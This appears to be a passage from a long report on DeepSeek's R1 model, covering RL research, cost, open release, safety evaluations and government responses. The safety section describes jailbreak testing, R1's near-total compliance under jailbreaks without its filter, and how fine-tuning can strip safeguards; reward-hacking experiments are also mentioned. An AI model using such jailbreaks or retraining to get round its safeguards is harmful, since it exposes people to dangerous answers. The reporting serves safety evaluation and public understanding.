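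Liu and colleagues gave mathematics problems to V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, and found that even before any RL it wrote "wait" and "aha" and rechecked its work. RL made this behavior far more common. The researchers also found that R1-Zero's responses with such reflection were not reliably more accurate than those without it.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the *Nature* paper, doubts that the model's chain of thought reveals much about how it reaches its answers. Training rewarded even the tangents and dead ends in a successful response. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, he calls it strange to train a model only on outcomes and then believe that it has learned something about the process. This is a good reason not to read the chain of thought as a faithful record, but it doesn't show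 that the text is useless to the model, which scores much better with it.

### Does RL create new ability?

The larger dispute is whether RL enabled V3-Base to solve new problems or only made it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Scores on single attempts can't distinguish between the two. A base model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. If RL raises the 1% to 50%, the model becomes far more useful, but the base model could already solve the problem. Researchers therefore compare pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, for large values of k.

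Yue and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, using several model families and tests of mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. RL had made the models more likely to produce solutions that already worked fairly often, but less likely to produce some that worked rarely. Distilled models, by contrast, solved problems that their base models could not.

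A model given hundreds of attempts may guess a numerical answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems and found valid solutions among them. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a lucky guess rarely passes a set of tests. DeepSeek had reported a similar result for its small mathematics model in 2024.

Kambhampati's account of R1 fits these results. If one of the model's 15 or so guesses at a problem is right, RL can make it the most likely guess. DeepSeek similarly says that V3-Base could already produce plausible candidate solutions, which RL could then identify and improve.

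RL failed on DeepSeek's 7-billion and 16-billion-parameter base models, which supports the same conclusion. In January 2025 Interconnects had also suggested that the method would probably fail on older base models, whose training text contained fewer instructions with answers.

In the main reply, *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia argued that earlier studies had stopped training too soon and had relied on mathematics problems that the base models already handled well. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science questions, and periodically updated the reference model, as DeepSeek had. The trained model almost always solved some puzzles that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. Gains were smallest where the starting model was already strong, and pass@k did not improve on some mathematics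 tests.

ProRL is good evidence that RL can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, at least when the problems are of an unfamiliar kind. But the experiment started from DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, which had already learned long reasoning from R1's solutions, so it does not show that RL could have done the same from an ordinary base model.

All of this work had a weakness, because nobody knows exactly what commercial base models were trained on. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (December 2025) addressed this by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so that the researchers controlled every example. RL raised pass@128 only when its problems were somewhat harder than those the model had mastered but still within reach. It could extend a skill to a new setting if about 1% of the original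 training data came from that setting, but not if practically none did.

This result helps reconcile the two sides. RL can build on what a base model knows, including by combining skills into longer solutions, but the model must sometimes succeed at the start. Training on problems that are too easy only makes existing solutions more frequent, which is probably what happened in many of the runs Yue and colleagues compared. However, small models doing artificial arithmetic are very different from R1, and the question remains unsettled for R1 itself. DeepSeek reports that R1 solved 90.0% of AIME 2024 problems at least once in 64 attempts, but gives no matching figure for V3-Base.

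### Text from OpenAI's models

V3-Base might have learned some of its reasoning from OpenAI's models, since its training data included web pages with answers from those models. DeepSeek acknowledges this possibility but denies deliberately adding such text in the last phase of pretraining. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the same statement, which outsiders can't check without the training data.

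V3-Base's training data ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1, and OpenAI has never shown o1's full chain of thought. The answers on those pages must therefore have come mostly from earlier models such as GPT-4, which did not reason at length.

DeepSeek's RL run on Qwen2-Math-7B serves as a control, because Alibaba released that model in August 2024, before any reasoning model was available to copy. After about 10,000 updates, it scored well above Alibaba's instruction-tuned version on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 (18.1% against 4.6% on the latter). The AIME 2025 gain is especially strong evidence because those problems did not exist when Alibaba trained the model. The experiment makes it unlikely that RL works only by bringing out reasoning copied from models like o1, but ordinary worked solutions written by people or older models may still have helped.

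People at OpenAI reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek told the *Nature* reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, told the journal's news team that he could not be completely sure. But he thought other laboratories' replications showed that the method could reach high performance without such copying, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

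### Peer review

*Nature* published the paper on September 17, 2025. R1 was thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. Tunstall welcomed the precedent because outsiders can't easily judge a system's risks when its developer shares little about it.

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* has more than 70 pages, while the whole January 2025 paper had about 20. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek toned down its humanlike descriptions of the model and added detail on its training data and safety. cdmHUB, an online research community, reports that reviewers also pressed for more on how DeepSeek had kept test questions out of the training data. The supplement includes the experiments on reward hacking and on the language reward, which are among the most useful parts for anyone trying to reproduce the work.

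R1 was still not fully reproducible after peer review. DeepSeek gave the reviewers training data as an attachment, but the January 2026 version of its paper still has "xxx" where the public link should be. Kambhampati praised the company's openness but still considers the language used to describe these models too humanlike. He also points out that no one can tell from a fixed test whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or remembered it. Huan Sun of Ohio State University, who was not named as a reviewer, found DeepSeek's denial about OpenAI's outputs as convincing as any publication could make it.

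### What R1 cost

The *Nature* supplement also gave R1's training cost for the first time. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the hours its Nvidia H800 GPUs ran by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Item | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the SFT data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

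The figures match the hardware and training times DeepSeek describes. It used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero (101,376 GPU-hours) and for about 80 hours to train R1 (40,960 GPU-hours). R1-Zero's 5.3 million practice responses cost about four cents each, including the training updates.

This total leaves out the base model. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 put that model's training at 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at the same price. R1's own training is 5% of the combined $5.87 million. Scientific American's introduction says that DeepSeek made R1 for $300,000, but the article itself adds the roughly $6 million for the base model and compares the sum with the tens of millions that rival models are thought to have cost.

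Even $5.87 million covers only the successful runs. DeepSeek prepared for R1 with experiments on a model of about 30 billion parameters, using older A100 GPUs that are not in the table. The table also omits the failed small models, the trials of step rewards and tree search, the distilled models, and the people who planned the work and checked the data. The V3 figure likewise excludes earlier research and test runs. Neither figure includes the cost of acquiring the GPUs, which is far higher than the cost of renting them for a few weeks.

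Outside estimates of that larger bill are rough. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on GPUs. Dario Amodei, the head of its competitor Anthropic, estimated that the 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips DeepSeek reportedly had cost around $1 billion. DeepSeek also used its chips to develop other models and serve users, so neither sum is the cost of R1. The $294,000 is closer to what another laboratory would pay to repeat the final training if it already had V3-Base, the data and a working method.

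## 2025 to 2026: open weights, use by others, safety and government responses

DeepSeek put the finished R1 model online for anyone to download, so most people who wanted to use it did not have to repeat its training.

### What DeepSeek released and what it kept

The MIT license lets people run, modify, sell and redistribute R1, as long as they pass on the copyright notice and the license text. DeepSeek had released V3 a month earlier under its own license. In its release note for R1, DeepSeek also allowed customers of its online service to train other models on R1's answers. OpenAI's terms, by contrast, restrict customers from using its models' outputs to build competing models.

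DeepSeek published the parameters of R1, R1-Zero and the six distilled models, along with code for running them. R1 is too large for an ordinary computer. At one byte per parameter it takes up about 671 gigabytes, more than eight of DeepSeek's 80-gigabyte H800 GPUs can hold, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives instructions for running it on 16. Those 16 GPUs would cost $32 an hour at the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its training costs. A company could spread this cost over many users, but for one person it made more sense to run a distilled model or pay for DeepSeek's service, which charged $2.19 per million output tokens, or about two cents for a typical competition problem.

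DeepSeek did not publish its training code or a full set of training data, and the data link in its paper was still a placeholder in January 2026. The company has continued to release parameters under open licenses, but not its training data. "Open weights" therefore describes R1 more accurately than "fully open-source", the term in DeepSeek's release note. Outsiders can study and change the model, but they can't check what data it was trained on. Some developers release more, including Nvidia, which publishes most of the data behind its Nemotron models, according to Brand and Lambert (2026) in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, part of a regular survey of open models.

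### The market reaction

DeepSeek introduced its chatbot app on January 15, 2025, five days before R1. By January 27 the app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. That day, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, fell by about a sixth.

Investors apparently feared that cheap Chinese models would reduce demand for expensive chips. But the cost figure circulating at the time, $5.6 million, was for V3 and had been public since December 2024. R1 was also weak evidence that demand would fall, because reasoning models need more computation for each answer.

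R1 and the attention it brought to DeepSeek's app probably triggered the fall in Nvidia's shares. The open weights contributed less, since people who installed the app were using a model on DeepSeek's servers.

### Adoption and later models

Developers had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times by September 2025, more than any other open-weight model, according to Scientific American's article on the *Nature* paper. Researchers also built on the smaller distilled models. Nvidia's ProRL experiment, for example, started from the smallest one.

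Later usage figures are less specific to R1. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, DeepSeek's models processed 14.37 trillion tokens between November 2024 and November 2025, the most of any open-weight family. That total includes V3 and two months of use before R1's release. DeepSeek's share of OpenRouter's traffic approached 20% in June 2026, after the release of V4. That month, Hale (2026), in *Many US tech firms are turning to China's DeepSeek*, linked the company's popularity with American firms to the cost of American models.

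DeepSeek has released no R2. Its main releases since R1 were:

| Date | Model | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 28, 2025 | R1-0528 | An update of R1 with higher scores on some tests |
| August 21, 2025 | V3.1 | One model that can answer with or without long reasoning |
| December 1, 2025 | V3.2 | A cheaper form of attention |
| April 24, 2026 | V4 (preview) | Two models, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, that can read a million tokens |
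| September 10, 2026 | V4.1-Flash | A new architecture that also accepts images |
| October 17, 2026 | V4.1-Flash-1017 | More RL on programming |

R1-0528 and the reasoning mode in V3.1 follow directly from R1. The extra RL on programming in V4.1-Flash-1017 also addresses a weakness that DeepSeek acknowledged in R1. The longer inputs, image support and new architecture came later and draw little on R1.

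Meta and Alibaba had released model weights before R1, and DeepSeek used some of those models for distillation. R1 put pressure on companies that kept their weights closed. Less than two weeks after R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open models. OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models in August 2025.

By October 2026 DeepSeek had strong competition among open models. Brand and Lambert reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked a model from Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, highest among open models, and that Xiaomi had used far more computation for RL on this model than on the previous version. They considered Reflection's Beam the strongest American model with a permissive license. Beam was less capable than the best open models but used few tokens per task. The best open models,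 most of them Chinese, were still some months behind the best closed ones in late 2026.

DeepSeek also began to release more of its software. In October 2026 it published DeepInfer, the system it uses to run its models for customers. Brand and Lambert expect other hosting companies to adopt it, which would lower the price of DeepSeek's models or raise the hosts' profits. They cite estimates that DeepSeek earns a gross margin of up to 90% on tokens with this system.

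### Safety without the filter

DeepSeek's online service has a filter that is not part of the downloadable model. The filter checks each user message against a list of keywords. If there is a match, it sends the conversation to V3 with a set of written safety standards, and V3's assessment determines whether the service withdraws the answer.

DeepSeek tested R1 with and without this filter on 1,120 questions about discrimination, crime, harmful behavior and ethics, half in Chinese and half in English. GPT-4o classified each response as safe, unsafe or a refusal. DeepSeek then combined the questions with jailbreak prompts, instructions worded to make a model ignore its safety training.

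| Model | Unsafe, direct questions | Unsafe, with jailbreaks | Refused, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| V3, no filter | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| R1, no filter | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1, with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

DeepSeek describes R1's safety without the filter as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. This is fair for direct questions and for a separate test in 50 languages, where R1 scored 74.2% and GPT-4o scored 75.2%. It is badly wrong for jailbreaks, which R1 almost never refused without the filter.

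The results for the three closed models include any filters their developers use, which makes R1 look worse without its filter. V3 is a better comparison because it has the same base model and DeepSeek also tested it without a filter. V3's unsafe rate under jailbreaks was less than half of R1's, so something in R1's training made it much easier to manipulate. The long reasoning may be responsible, or DeepSeek may have done too little safety training, since it used the harmlessness reward only in the last 400 steps of RL.

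R1's reasoning can also be unsafe even when its answer is safe. On HarmBench, a public safety test where higher scores are safer, R1 without the filter scored 58.0% with its chain of thought hidden and 35.0% with it included. DeepSeek attributes much of the poor result to questions about copyright, such as requests for song lyrics, so the low score overstates the physical danger.

DeepSeek advises developers who offer R1 to the public to add a similar filter, and it published the instructions it gives V3 for filtering. Developers can therefore rebuild most of the protection, but someone who wants harmful answers will leave the filter out. DeepSeek also acknowledges that users can weaken the model's remaining safeguards by fine-tuning it, and that better reasoning can make a dangerous plan more workable.

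The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found the same weakness in R1-0528, the May 2025 update. It published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* in September 2025. With a common jailbreaking method, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. The center belongs to a government competing with China over AI, but its result for R1-0528 is close to DeepSeek's own figure for R1.

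### Censorship

The center also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did. Some of the censorship on DeepSeek's service may come from the filter, whose standards require answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". But R1 also learned to refuse some questions during its safety training, as its lower score on Chinese factual questions showed. A downloaded copy of R1 runs without the filter but still has this training.

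Because R1's weights are open, others can retrain the model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 it had fine-tuned to answer questions on topics censored in China. Retraining can also remove the model's safeguards against harmful requests.

### Did DeepSeek distill American models?

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied to *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had copied OpenAI's reasoning. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using fraudulent accounts to collect conversations with its model Claude for training.

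The US government went further on September 8, 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and three other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to the advisory, DeepSeek ran organized campaigns targeting reasoning and other abilities to train R1 and V3. The companies allegedly got around geographic restrictions through intermediaries and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

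NSA, CISA and FBI accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object to its scale and to the breach of the American companies' terms of use. Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice in talks with the United States in July 2026, according to a Reuters article that November, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

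If DeepSeek did train the chat version of V3 on the outputs of American models, those outputs would have indirectly influenced R1, because R1's training data included general examples from V3's SFT data. Distillation is a less convincing explanation for R1's reasoning, since R1-Zero was trained without SFT and other teams have successfully used RL on other base models.

### Government restrictions

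Governments began restricting DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release, mostly because of the app. The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* gave state employees and contractors until February 12, 2025 to delete DeepSeek's applications from government-issued devices, and banned their use on state wireless networks. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes similar executive action in Texas and New York, and bills in Georgia and Kansas that would also cover other Chinese models. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February, and Australia ordered its removal from all federal government systems. In December 2025, a US law excluded DeepSeek from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, with exceptions for purposes such as research and testing.

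The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) extended the exclusion to federal civilian agencies in an order it issued on July 24, 2026 but did not publish until October (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*). The agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, along with other companies' products that use DeepSeek's technology. Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, 2026, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*).

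Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) quotes the order at length. Agencies can request an exception within 60 days after the order was issued if, for example, removal would interfere with a critical function. If the 60 days began on July 24, the deadline was September 22, four weeks before the public learned of the order.

Most of the risks that DHS lists come from DeepSeek's service. The company's servers are in China, where the law gives the government broad access to private companies' systems, and the order says that prompts from government staff could reveal useful intelligence. It also cites security flaws in the iPhone app. None of this applies to an agency that runs R1 on its own computers, where the order says only that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". This argument is much weaker, though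 CAISI's results on how easily R1-0528 can be manipulated would have supported a stronger one.

It is also unclear whether the order covers models that others have fine-tuned from DeepSeek's or trained on their outputs, a question Brand and Lambert raise. Nvidia, for instance, has relied heavily on DeepSeek's models to train its Nemotron models. A broad reading could therefore exclude American products that never send data to China. China's foreign ministry objected that the United States was stretching the concept of national security and politicizing trade, according to Bot Mutiny.

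In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get government approval before sharing frontier AI models and some other technologies abroad. Open-source technologies would be approved automatically, so the proposal would not stop a release like R1's. Brand and Lambert thought the alarmed reaction was overblown, and reported other observers' view that the real target may be the sale of Chinese AI start-ups to foreign buyers. But once an approval system exists, the government could end the automatic approvals.

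### The arguments over open release

One argument for releasing R1's weights is that open weights allow research that would otherwise be impossible. Liu and colleagues needed the weights of V3-Base, which DeepSeek had also released, to show that the model already rechecked its work before any RL. Open weights also let hospitals, companies and governments use a model without sending their data to its developer, and they let hosting companies compete on price. DeepSeek emphasizes access for people who cannot afford large amounts of computation.

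The main argument against releasing the weights is that nobody can take them back. A company that discovers a dangerous weakness in a model on its own servers can add a filter, block an account or withdraw the model. DeepSeek can do this for its own service but not for the copies that people have downloaded, including those retrained to be less safe.

Whether open release is justified depends largely on how much harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with other models or a search engine. The jailbreak tests don't measure this, because they count unsafe answers whether or not those answers would help anyone cause serious harm. The research benefits of R1 are well documented, and withdrawing it now would achieve little because stronger open models are available. Open release is harder to justify for future models. Open models are only months behind closed ones,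 so any dangerous ability that a company now keeps behind filters could soon be available without them.
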